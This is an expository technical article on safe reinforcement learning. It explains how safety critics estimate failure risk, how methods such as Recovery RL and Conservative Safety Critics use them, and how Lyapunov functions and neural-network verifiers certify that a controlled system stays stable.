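$$\rho^{\pi}(s)=\Pr\big[s_t\in F\ \text{for some } t\ge 0\;\big|\;s_0=s,\ \pi\big]$$

A simpler approach would be to give the agent a large negative reward for failing. One objection is that the designer would then not know how likely failure is. Another is that, in a chemical plant that might explode, the penalty would put human lives on the same scale as the plant's output.

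To learn the risk, the agent treats it as a sum of costs. Let $c(s)$ be 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. Since the first failure ends the run, the total cost is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 equals the probability that it is 1, so the risk is the expected total cost, without discounting. Separating the first step from the rest gives a recursive equation for the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

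$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=c(s)+\big(1-c(s)\big)\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

In a failure state the risk is 1. Anywhere else, it is the average risk of whatever comes next. A safety critic is a function that the agent trains to satisfy this equation. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so after each step it moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the value suggested by the transition it has just observed:

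$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)+\alpha\Big[c(s)+\big(1-c(s)\big)Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\Big]$$

If the critic is a neural network, training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the bracketed target.

Suppose a rover is on a patch of sand beside the crater. When it drives forward, it has a 10% chance of sliding into the crater, a 50% chance of reaching base, where the run ends safely, and a 40% chance of spinning its wheels and staying put. The three states are sand, base and crater. The crater has risk 1 and the base has risk 0, so the risk $q$ of driving forward from the sand satisfies

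$$q=0.1\times 1+0.5\times 0+0.4\,q,\qquad\text{so}\quad q=\tfrac{0.1}{0.6}\approx 0.167.$$

Repeated substitution gives the same answer. Starting from 0, the estimate rises to 0.1, then 0.14, then 0.156, as it includes the slides that follow one wheelspin, then two, and so on.

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm looks for a policy with high reward whose risk stays below a limit $\omega$. It maximises $\xi V-\rho$, where $V$ is the expected reward and $\rho$ is the risk. The weight $\xi$ starts at zero, which gives the least risky policy, and rises until some state's risk exceeds the limit. In a test on a 36-square grid where 21% of moves went in the wrong direction, with $\omega=0.13$, the policy that maximised reward alone left two ordinary squares above the limit, while the algorithm's policy left none. The limit applies only to the final policy, so the agent can fail any number of times while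 learning.

### What discounting hides

Most later methods multiply future risk by a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ below 1, which helps learning converge. With a factor of 0.7, the equation for the sand becomes $q=0.7\,(0.1+0.4q)$, and $q$ falls from 0.167 to 0.097. A rule that blocks every action scoring 0.1 or more would now let the rover drive forward.

Discounting can only lower the estimate, so any error it introduces understates the risk. Geibel and Wysotzki pointed this out and suggested keeping two estimates, a discounted one for learning and an undiscounted one to compare with the limit. The later methods described here apply their thresholds to the discounted estimate.

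Discounting limits how early the critic can warn of danger. A failure certain to happen $k$ steps from now scores $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$, so with a factor of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, the warning comes at most six steps ahead. Small risks that recur may never trigger a warning. If the rover has a 4% chance of falling at every step, its discounted risk is always 0.085 and every action is allowed, even though the rover has an 87% chance of falling within 50 steps.

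### Who supplies the failures

If the rover has never slid into the crater, every target in the update is zero, and so is the estimated risk. The rover has a 16% chance of getting off the sand safely ten times in a row, and the critic would then still rate the sand as perfectly safe. A neural network may generalise from failures in similar places, but only if some have occurred. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) raised this objection to Geibel and Wysotzki's method, arguing that the agent would have to go through car collisions, helicopter crashes or company bankruptcies repeatedly to learn the risk.

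The failures can come from a simulator, from recordings, or from accidents early in training. Three designs from 2020 each used a different source.

### Practising where failure is cheap

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, let the agent fail in a practice environment, usually for 500,000 steps, and then use the critic to restrain it on a harder task. A critic that learned from all the practice data would be too pessimistic. Early in practice the agent acts almost at random, so even careful actions are often followed by reckless ones and look dangerous. The critic therefore estimates the risk of a policy that the critic itself restrains:

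$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)\propto\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s)&\text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)<\varepsilon\\ 0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent samples several actions, discards those the critic scores above the threshold and chooses among the rest. If none remain, it takes the sampled action with the lowest score. On the new task, the training objective also includes a penalty that steers the policy towards actions with scores below the threshold.

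All three experiments took place in simulation. In the first, an agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round, and it fell in about 1% of the time while learning. In the second, a four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second learned to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, about a third as often as an unrestrained agent. In the third, a robot hand learned to turn a cube. The hand dropped the cube less often with this method than with any other, but the unrestrained agent became better at the task. These rates don't count falls during practice.

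Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy the agent runs on the new task has a discounted failure probability below $\varepsilon$. The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The critic's estimates are exact for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- The practice data cover everything the agent meets later.
- Every safe state has an action with some chance of leading to another safe state. (This is weaker than having a low-risk action, since the chance could be 1%.)
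- Any action that can lead directly to failure does so with probability above $\varepsilon$.

The last assumption excludes small risks such as the rover's 4% chance of falling at each step. Srinivasan and colleagues say they make these assumptions only for the analysis, not in the experiments. Their code also differs from the algorithm in the proof. It computes the critic's targets with actions from the unrestrained policy, because early in training the critic overestimated the risk so much that it ruled out most safe actions. The theorem therefore does not cover the measured fall rates.

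### Learning from accidents, with a bias towards caution

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, do without a practice stage. The agent learns on the task itself from a signal that reports only whether it has failed. They acknowledge that zero failures is then impossible, because the agent must fail a few times to learn what failure is. To keep the number low, they train the critic to overestimate risk. It minimises

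$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q_{\text{risk}}-\text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the stored experience and $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the bias. The squared term is the usual one. The bracket lowers the estimated risk of actions in the stored data and raises it for actions the current policy would choose, so an action the policy has only recently begun to favour looks dangerous until the agent has data on it. (Wendl and colleagues get a pessimistic cost estimate from a learned model of the dynamics instead.)

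The threshold changes as training goes on:

$$\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)\big(\chi-\hat V\big)$$

Here $\chi$ is the failure rate per episode that the designer will accept and $\hat V$ is the rate in the previous batch of episodes. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\chi=0.03$ and a recent rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate exceeds 0.03, the threshold is negative, so no probability can fall below it. The agent then takes the lowest-scoring of 100 sampled actions.

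On five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps and pushing a block without toppling it, the method cut failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods. Failures fell below the chosen limit only after about 500 episodes. Even with $\chi=0$, the agent failed quite a few times, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training. On the car task, failures dropped considerably when the agent started with 1,000 recorded steps labelled as safe or unsafe.

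Their main theorem limits the expected probability of failure after each policy update. With high probability,

$$V_{\text{new}}-\chi\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_C\;-\;\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}\;+\;\zeta$$

where $\zeta$ is the sampling error in $\hat V$, $\Delta$ is the average overestimate, $\delta$ limits how far one update can move the policy, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any state. At the paper's settings of $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the first term on the right is $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. Nobody can compute $\epsilon_C$ before the update, so the paper uses its worst-case value of 2, which makes the term 2,800. To bring the bound back down to $\chi$, the overestimate $\Delta$ would have to exceed 28, but the method caps the critic's estimates at 1. At these settings, the worst-case calculation places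 no useful limit on failures.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also say that the guarantee does not hold early in training, when the critic is inaccurate and the agent has to act even if none of its 100 samples passes. Accidents are also most likely then. A further theorem shows that if the designer tightens $\chi$ at the right rate, total failures over $T$ steps grow no faster than $\sqrt{|S||A|T}$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. This theorem requires the same overestimate to be large enough. For a robot with continuous joint angles, $|S|$ is infinite, so the bound places no limit on failures.

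### Recorded failures and a recovery policy

A critic that only filters actions does not help when every action the policy proposes is bad. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains two policies: a task policy that pursues reward and ignores safety, and a backup, called the recovery policy, that chooses actions to minimise the critic's estimate. If the task policy proposes an action with $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)>\varepsilon$, the recovery policy acts instead. The recovery policy only has to reach a nearby state that is safe enough, whereas Eysenbach and colleagues' earlier critic estimated the chance of getting back to the starting conditions.

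Switching between policies makes it harder for the task policy to learn. If the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy steers away, the stored experience contains only the steering. The task policy never learns what its proposal led to and may keep repeating it. Thananjeyan and colleagues solve this by storing the task policy's proposed action with the result that followed. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

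The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded failures, which the experimenters caused on purpose. In the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the object tasks, the agent had to lift a block without toppling others, and the experimenters added noise to a working controller when the gripper came close. The table lists the amount of data and how many violations it contains. The warning distance, calculated from each task's discount factor and threshold, is the furthest ahead that a failure that is certain would trigger the recovery policy. The last column gives the share of training violations that occurred while the recovery policy was in control. The warning distance and last column are for the version whose recovery policy does not plan with a learned model.

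| Task | Recorded steps | Violations among them | Warning distance | Violations with recovery policy in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 2 steps | 83% |
| Maze from camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 5 steps | 72% |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 4 steps | 95% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 6 steps | 55% |
| Physical robot avoiding obstacles | 6,000 | 649 | 5 steps | 0% |

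When failures occurred in simulation, the recovery policy was usually already in control. The critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy could not escape. In the failures on the physical robot, a surgical research arm guided by camera images, the critic missed the danger every time. A discount factor closer to 1 lets the critic detect danger from farther away, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if it is too close to 1, high risk estimates spread across the whole map and the critic can no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones.

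The Recovery RL paper compares methods by the ratio of successes to violations, adding 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the physical robot, with three runs per method. Most of the competing methods used the same pretrained critic, so much of the gain must come from how Recovery RL uses it. The ratio can also rise because the agent succeeds more often, without any drop in violations, so the separate counts are more informative. By those counts, Recovery RL was among the methods with the fewest violations on every simulated task.

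Performance got much worse without pretraining on the recorded failures, but only slightly worse when the critic and recovery policy stopped learning during the task. On the block-lifting task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough, which would include about 18 violations if the proportion of violations stayed the same. The paper leaves formal safety guarantees to future work.

### Newer predictors and their violation counts

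The source of the failures still makes a large difference in 2026. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) trains a critic to judge options, which are short sequences of behaviour that the agent selects as a unit. One of its test maps has a military zone and a school that the agent must avoid during school hours. The agent had almost no violations on this map with a pretrained critic. When the critic learned during the task, the agent had 87% and 83% fewer violations than the two baselines that also solved the task reliably. In another comparison, the reductions were 99% with pretraining and about 80% without, which leaves about 10 and 200 violations for every 1,000 by the baseline.

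*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) collects failures in a simulator with randomised physics and disturbances. Its critic predicts the probability of staying safe for the next $H$ steps, so the designer sets how far ahead it warns by choosing $H$. Training gives more weight to imminent violations than to distant ones. Several networks make the prediction, and the method uses the more pessimistic of them. It then changes the proposed action as little as possible to make it acceptable.

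Other work explores with optimistic cost estimates, the reverse of Bharadhwaj and colleagues' approach. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the exploring policy uses a lower bound on cost and an upper bound on reward. This keeps a critic that overestimates cost from ruling out good actions, but an action with a low estimated cost may have a high true cost. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) applies the idea to agents that also learn from data collected by earlier policies.

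*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for methods with a cost budget, measures how far each method exceeds its budget during training. On a task with a running humanoid, every method was within budget at the end of training, but all except one had exceeded it earlier. P3O, the method with the highest average learning efficiency, exceeded the budget by more than 100% on average.

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, try to do without failure data altogether. They start from a behaviour policy $\pi_b$ that they assume never leaves the safe set, built from an existing controller or from recordings of safe runs. The agent learns the value $Q$ of different actions from this policy's experience, and when actions are discrete its final policy is

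$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ controls how closely it stays to $\pi_b$. An action that $\pi_b$ never takes keeps a probability of zero however high its estimated reward, so the agent doesn't need a critic to rule it out.

This method's safety depends on the assumption about $\pi_b$. Lim and colleagues accept a small chance of unsafe states in practice, and say that a policy fitted to recordings does not strictly guarantee safety. Reweighting can greatly increase that chance. Suppose $\pi_b$ takes a risky shortcut 1% of the time, and the shortcut's estimated value is $5\lambda$ higher than the alternatives' because no recorded run has ended badly there. The final policy then takes the shortcut about 60% of the time.

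## Guaranteeing stability with a Lyapunov function

A safety critic's estimates depend on the failures in its training data, and they prove nothing about states that no agent has visited. For a system that has to stay near an operating point, designers can use control theory to prove stability. They must find a function that roughly measures how far the system is from its target, then show that the policy lowers the function's value at every step. Such a function is called a Lyapunov function, after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who introduced the idea in the 1890s.

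### From one step to a whole region

As before, the motion under a policy is $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,\pi(x_t))$, with the target at the origin. A Lyapunov function $v$ is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a valley. The level set $\mathcal V(c)=\{x: v(x)\le c\}$ contains every state no higher than $c$. The decrease condition is

$$v\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big)<v(x)\quad\text{for every } x\ne 0 \text{ in } \mathcal V(c).$$

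If the condition holds and the dynamics are continuous, a bounded level set $\mathcal V(c)$ is a region of attraction. Berkenkamp and colleagues took this result from a control textbook and present it as Theorem 1 in their 2017 paper.

The system stays inside $\mathcal V(c)$ because if the present state has a value of at most $c$, the next state's value is lower still. It also converges to the target. The values $v(x_0),v(x_1),\dots$ keep falling and cannot go below zero, so they approach some limit $\ell$. If $\ell$ were positive, the system would remain forever among the states with values between $\ell$ and $c$. The target is not one of these states, so every step from them lowers $v$, and by continuity the drop is at least some fixed amount $m>0$. After more than $(c-\ell)/m$ steps the value would be below $\ell$, which is a contradiction. The limit is therefore zero, and only the target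 has value zero.

The condition has to hold throughout the level set. If it fails at states with values between 2 and 2.5, the designers can still certify $\mathcal V(1.9)$ but not $\mathcal V(3)$, because the value of a system that starts above 2.5 might stop decreasing when it reaches that range. They can also enforce a threshold by choosing $c$ so that the certified level set contains no forbidden states, since a system that starts in the set stays there.

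Work on constrained MDPs also uses the word "Lyapunov", but with a different meaning. Wendl and colleagues list a 2018 method by Chow and colleagues under "Lyapunov stability", alongside other methods that aim to keep every policy produced during training within the constraints. A policy can satisfy these constraints without bringing the system to an equilibrium, so such a guarantee does not establish a region of attraction.

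### Allowing for an imperfect model

If designers knew $f$ exactly, they could check the decrease condition before the system moved. Usually they have only an approximation, and a check based on it can be wrong. In *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) simulated an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep upright. The motor was too weak to bring the rod back once it leaned more than 30 degrees. Their simplified model put the mass a third too low and ignored friction. The region of attraction calculated from that model included states from which the pendulum could not recover.

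They therefore estimated the region from experiments, starting from a small area of 5 degrees either side of upright that they took to be safe. After 100 measurements, the estimate lay inside the true region. The policy stayed fixed throughout. The 2017 method also improves the policy, and it splits the dynamics into two parts:

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)=h(x_t,u_t)+g(x_t,u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the action, $h$ is the model the designers already have, and $g$ is its unknown error. The system is deterministic, but the measurements are noisy. After each measurement, a Gaussian process gives a prediction $\mu_{n-1}(x,u)$ of the next state and an error bound $\beta_n\sigma_{n-1}(x,u)$.

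The agent needs to know how high the next state could be. If $v$ changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance, and the true next state is within $\beta_n\sigma_{n-1}$ of the prediction, then the next value is at most

$$u_n(x,u)=v\big(\mu_{n-1}(x,u)\big)+L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_{n-1}(x,u).$$

The full algorithm intersects its intervals, as SafeOpt does, so this upper bound never rises. If $u_n(x,\pi(x))<v(x)$, the policy moves the system from $x$ to a state with a lower value of $v$, even in the worst case.

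### Checking a grid instead of every state

No computer can test infinitely many states one at a time. The algorithm tests a grid on which every state lies within distance $\tau$ of some grid point, and it demands some extra decrease to cover the gaps:

$$u_n(x,\pi(x))<v(x)-L_{\Delta v}\,\tau,\qquad L_{\Delta v}=L_vL_f(L_\pi+1)+L_v$$

$L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. The margin comes from following a small shift in the state through one step. Moving the state by $\tau$ changes its present value by at most $L_v\tau$ and the action by at most $L_\pi\tau$, so the state and action together shift by at most $(1+L_\pi)\tau$. The next state shifts by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$, and its value changes by at most $L_vL_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$. Adding the bounds on the two changes in value gives $L_{\Delta v}\tau$.

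By Theorem 2, if every grid point in $\mathcal V(c)$ passes this test, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the decrease condition holds everywhere in $\mathcal V(c)$, and $\mathcal V(c)$ is a region of attraction. The theorem requires a known Lyapunov function, valid Lipschitz constants, and error bounds that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, contain the true dynamics at every state and action after any number of measurements.

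A one-dimensional example shows how the test behaves. Take $v(x)=x^2$ on the interval from $-2$ to 2, where the slope of $v$ is never steeper than 4, so $L_v=4$. Suppose the model predicts that the policy halves the state at each step. Most of the data come from near the target, so let the error bound grow with distance as $\beta\sigma=0.1|x|^3$. With a margin of 0.1, a grid point passes if

$$0.25x^2+0.4|x|^3<x^2-0.1.$$

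At $x=1$ the left side is 0.65 and the right side is 0.9, so the point passes. At $x=1.9$ the sides are 3.65 and 3.51, so the point fails. Points pass when $|x|$ is between about 0.42 and 1.79. If further measurements halve the error bound, this range extends out to $|x|=2$.

Some of this caution comes from using a single slope limit for the whole interval. At $x=2$, the worst next state that the original error bound allows is 1.8. Its value is 3.24, well below the required 3.9, but the formula gives an upper bound of 4.2. For this reason, Berkenkamp and colleagues used local Lipschitz constants for $v$ in their experiment, and they report that this made exploration much faster.

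More data cannot help states near zero pass the test. For $|x|$ below about 0.32, $v(x)$ is less than the margin, so the next value would have to be negative. The designers must therefore start with a policy they already know is stable around the target. In this example, the known stable region must extend about 0.42 on either side, and the certified region then extends to 1.79. The algorithm lets states in the initial region pass by definition. When it changes the policy, it must keep the initial policy's actions at any grid points in that region that cannot pass the test on their own.

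### Choosing a policy and a place to measure

The region depends on the policy, so the idealised algorithm chooses both together. Among all policies with Lipschitz constant at most $L_\pi$, it selects the policy $\pi_n$ that passes the test on the largest level set, $\mathcal V(c_n)$. By Theorem 3, which follows directly from Theorem 2 under the same assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the certified set $\mathcal V(c_n)$ lies inside the true region of attraction of $\pi_n$ for all $n$ simultaneously.

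To enlarge the region, the agent has to try other actions. It does not need each of them to move the system downhill. It needs only to land somewhere from which $\pi_n$ can bring the system back. The safe state-action set is therefore

$$\mathcal S_n=\{(x,u): x\in\mathcal V(c_n),\ u_n(x,u)\le c_n\}.$$

In the example, the certified region has $c=1.79^2\approx3.2$. Suppose the system is at $x=1$ and the error bound for an untried action is 0.1. If the model predicts that the action leads to 1.5, the upper bound is $1.5^2+4\times0.1=2.65$. This is below $c$, so the agent may try the action, even though it is predicted to more than double the value of the Lyapunov function. If the prediction is 1.7, the upper bound is 3.29, which exceeds $c$, so the agent may not try the action.

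The agent measures the pair in $\mathcal S_n$ with the widest interval between the lower and upper bounds on the next value. In the example, this width is $0.8|x|^3$ for the policy's own actions, so the agent goes to the edge of the region, where new data can expand it most. The policy $\pi_n$ is also the backup policy. Whenever the exploring policy proposes an action for which the upper bound on the next value exceeds $c_n$, the agent uses $\pi_n$ instead, which brings the system back towards the target.

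The exploration theorem, Theorem 4, covers a more cautious version of the algorithm. That version chooses from a finite list of actions and uses Lipschitz constants to extend the safe set outwards from pairs it has already certified. The theorem adds three assumptions to those of Theorem 2:

- The model error $g$ has a norm below a known bound, which also determines $\beta_n$.
- The measurement noise has no heavier tails than a normal distribution.
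- The agent can take its measurements at the pairs the rule selects.

The following guarantees then hold jointly with probability at least $1-\delta$. The certified level set always lies inside the policy's true region of attraction, and no measurement takes the system out of that region. After a finite number of measurements, the safe set includes every pair that an ideal learner could certify if it knew the value after each safe step to within $\varepsilon$. The safe set never includes a pair that the ideal learner could not certify with perfect knowledge.

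Berkenkamp and colleagues use "full exploration" to mean this last result. It applies to one Lyapunov function, and a different function might certify a larger region. The number of measurements required grows with the number of state-action pairs on the grid and with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ at least quadruples that number.

### The practical version and the pendulum

Searching over all policies for the largest region is computationally intractable. The practical version uses gradient descent to train a neural-network policy to lower its predicted long-term cost, with a penalty at grid points that come too close to failing the test. The algorithm then holds the policy fixed and looks for the largest level set in which every grid point passes.

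This version keeps the safety guarantee because the test comes after the policy update and does not depend on the quality of the update. A bad update gives a smaller region, and the agent can go back to the previous policy. This version no longer guarantees full exploration, since gradient descent may never find the policy with the largest region.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their method on a simulated inverted pendulum, whose state is its angle and speed. The prior model underestimated the mass and ignored friction, so the initial policy designed for it pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small area. The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. After 50 measurements, the region certified as stable was much larger than the initial one and still lay inside the true stable region. The pendulum never fell, and the learned policy controlled it far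 better than the initial policy.

Because the experiment used $\beta=2$, the theorems' joint guarantee does not cover the run. The absence of falls is an empirical result from one simulated system with two state variables.

### Finding a Lyapunov function

The theory assumes a Lyapunov function is given, but there is no general method for finding one. For a mechanical system with friction, energy is a natural candidate. Berkenkamp and colleagues used the policy's long-term cost. If every step taken while the system is away from the target has a positive cost $r$, the total cost from a state satisfies $v(x)=r(x,\pi(x))+v(f(x,\pi(x)))$, so $v$ falls by $r$ at each step.

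That argument works without discounting, but the pendulum experiment used a discounted cost. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the next value is $(v(x)-r)/\gamma$, which is lower than $v(x)$ only if $r>(1-\gamma)v(x)$. For $\gamma=0.9$, this means the current step's cost $r$ must exceed a tenth of the total $v(x)$. A discounted cost is therefore only a candidate Lyapunov function, and the grid test is needed to check whether it decreases.

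Later work trains a neural network to be the Lyapunov function. Most of it describes motion in continuous time, $\dot x=f(x)$, where $f$ now gives the velocity under the policy. The decrease condition becomes $\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)<0$, so the system always moves in a direction that lowers $V$. Training penalises the network at sampled states where $V$ is not positive or does not decrease.

A network can satisfy the conditions at every sampled state but violate them at states in between, so a second program, the verifier, searches for violations. The training program adds these counterexamples to its data and retrains the network. This repeats until the verifier proves that no counterexamples remain.

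In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a policy and a Lyapunov function together for a pole balanced on a cart. After the first stage, every run passed a test in which sampled trajectories had to reach the target, but none passed formal verification. After the second stage, which trained on counterexamples, every run passed both. A policy may well work before anyone has a valid proof that it does, and sampled trajectories cannot show whether the proof is valid.

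Learned Lyapunov functions can also certify larger regions than traditional ones. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) compared regions that the pendulum cannot leave. A standard linear controller with a quadratic Lyapunov function gave a region covering 23% of the state space they considered, and an earlier neural method gave 29%. Their own method gave 72% to 75%.

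Traditional forms of Lyapunov function don't work for some systems. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) tested the system $\dot x_1=-x_1+x_1x_2$, $\dot x_2=-x_2$. It settles at zero from every starting point, but mathematicians have proved that no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it on the whole plane. Their program trained and verified a neural Lyapunov function on a square of side 20 in about 8 seconds.

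The older forms of Lyapunov function are still useful when combined with neural networks. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds a neural network to a quadratic function, so that training starts from a sensible shape and the network makes the function more flexible.

### Replacing the fixed grid

In the one-dimensional example, let $L_f=1$ and $L_\pi=0.5$. Then $L_{\Delta v}=4\times1.5+4=10$, and a margin of 0.1 requires $\tau=0.01$. Each grid point covers a length of 0.02, so the interval needs about 200 points. With 200 points along each axis, a system with six state variables needs $200^6$, or 64 trillion, grid points.

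Even that many points is too few, because the theorem uses the sum of the distances along all the axes. An ordinary grid in six dimensions therefore has to be six times finer along each axis. That requires $1{,}200^6$ points, or about $3\times10^{18}$, which would take roughly 95,000 years to test at a million per second. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a grid that adapts to the function.

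Neural-network verifiers do something similar. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used verifier that takes a box of states and calculates a lower bound on the decrease anywhere inside it. If the bound is positive, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise the verifier splits the box in two and tries again, so it uses small boxes only where the condition is close to failing.

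Suppose the designers know that the next state is exactly $0.5x$, and again use $v=x^2$. For states between 1 and 2, the present value is at least 1 and the next value is at most 1, so the simplest bound on the decrease is 0, which doesn't prove that $v$ decreases. Splitting the box at 1.5 shows that the decrease is at least $1-0.5625=0.4375$ between 1 and 1.5, and at least $2.25-1=1.25$ between 1.5 and 2. If the verifier keeps halving boxes towards zero, 22 boxes on each side cover everything from 2 down to about 0.001. The fixed grid uses 100 points on each side and cannot certify anything below 0.36, even with a perfect model.

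Practical verifiers use tighter bounds than this one. Alpha-beta-CROWN works backwards from the Lyapunov function through the dynamics and the policy, and bounds the result by a linear function of the state. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. Wei and colleagues use slopes and curvature. They prove that for a smooth function of $n$ variables and a required precision of $\Delta$, a verifier that uses only the function's values and a Lipschitz constant needs a number of boxes that grows as $(1/\Delta)^n$ in the worst case. If the verifier also uses slopes, the worst-case number grows as $(1/\Delta)^{n/2}$. For $n=6$ and $\Delta=0.001$, ignoring constants, using slopes reduces the number from $10^{18}$ to $10^9$.

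A verifier that works on boxes also has to deal with level sets, which are rarely box-shaped. For discrete time, Li and colleagues' tutorial gives a condition for every state $x$ in a box $B$. Let $F(x)$ be the next state under the policy and $\kappa$ a small positive number. Then either

$$V(x)\ge\rho,\qquad\text{or}\qquad V(F(x))\le(1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ and }\ F(x)\in B.$$

States above level $\rho$ need no check, since they are outside the region the designers want to certify. Requiring $F(x)$ to stay in the box prevents a single step from taking the system somewhere nobody has checked.

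Yarbrough and colleagues use the piecewise linear structure of a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Because $V$ is linear within each piece, it is positive throughout the piece if it is positive at the corners. Its gradient is also constant there, so the decrease condition involves only one fixed direction and the true dynamics. Their program lists all the pieces, checks them in parallel, and returns a counterexample from every piece that fails.

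The table shows how far these methods reached in 2025 and 2026. Yarbrough and colleagues' times include training, while the others cover verification alone.

| Work | System | State variables | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Pole on a cart | 4 | Decrease proved outside a small area around the target | 21 hours |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | Proof only that the system cannot leave one level set | 58 hours |
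| Li and colleagues (2025) | Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | No proof; over a million sampled trajectories converged | n/a |
| Wei and colleagues | Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | Decrease proved under bounded disturbances | 5 to 8 minutes |
| Wei and colleagues | Industrial robot arm | 8 | Decrease proved under bounded disturbances | 5 to 10 hours |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Two-jointed arm with a neural controller | 4 | Stability proved | 53 minutes |
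| Yarbrough and colleagues | Epidemic spreading through a network | 10 | Stability proved | 77 seconds |

The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The epidemic model has ten, but it has no neural controller, and its Lyapunov function has only 107 flat pieces. The arm has four variables, and its Lyapunov function needs 3,010 pieces. The two planar quadrotor results are not directly comparable because the teams used different Lyapunov functions, policies and regions, but Wei and colleagues proved the stronger property in minutes.

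Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that verifying a piecewise-linear Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A single state that violates the Lyapunov conditions is enough to refute a candidate, but there may be no comparably short proof that no such state exists. Every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. Better verifiers have raised the number of state variables that can be handled from two to between four and ten, depending on the system, but a walking robot has dozens of joint angles and speeds, far more than these verifiers have handled.

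### What happens at the target

The difficulty near zero also remains in newer work. All three teams leave out a small area around the target, where the required decrease is too slight for a computer to verify. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude states within a millionth of a unit of the target. Li and colleagues exclude a small level set $V\le c_1$. They prove that if $V$ decreases everywhere between $c_1$ and a higher level $c_2$, and the system cannot leave through the sides of the box, then every trajectory that starts below $c_2$ drops below $c_1$ in finite time and stays there. This guarantees that the system ends up close to the target, but not that it settles exactly there.

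A check that skips the area around the target can miss errors there, such as a policy that does not hold the system still at the target. Li and colleagues report this error in two earlier methods for learning controllers. Because the target was not a resting point, the claim that the system converges to it was unsound.

### Proofs about a model and proofs about a system

These verifiers start from known equations of motion, whereas Berkenkamp and colleagues' agent has to learn part of the dynamics. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) tests whether programs can verify the stability of a planar quadrotor. It simplifies the calculation by replacing the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate the quadrotor. A successful proof therefore applies to that network, and extends to the quadrotor only if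 someone also bounds the difference between the two.

Wei and colleagues' method allows for such a difference. They add a disturbance to the dynamics and assume that its size in state $x$ is at most a known amount $\epsilon(x)$. The Lyapunov function then has to decrease whatever the disturbance does:

$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x))+\big\|\nabla V(x)^{\top}G\big\|\,\epsilon(x)\le-\omega(x)$$

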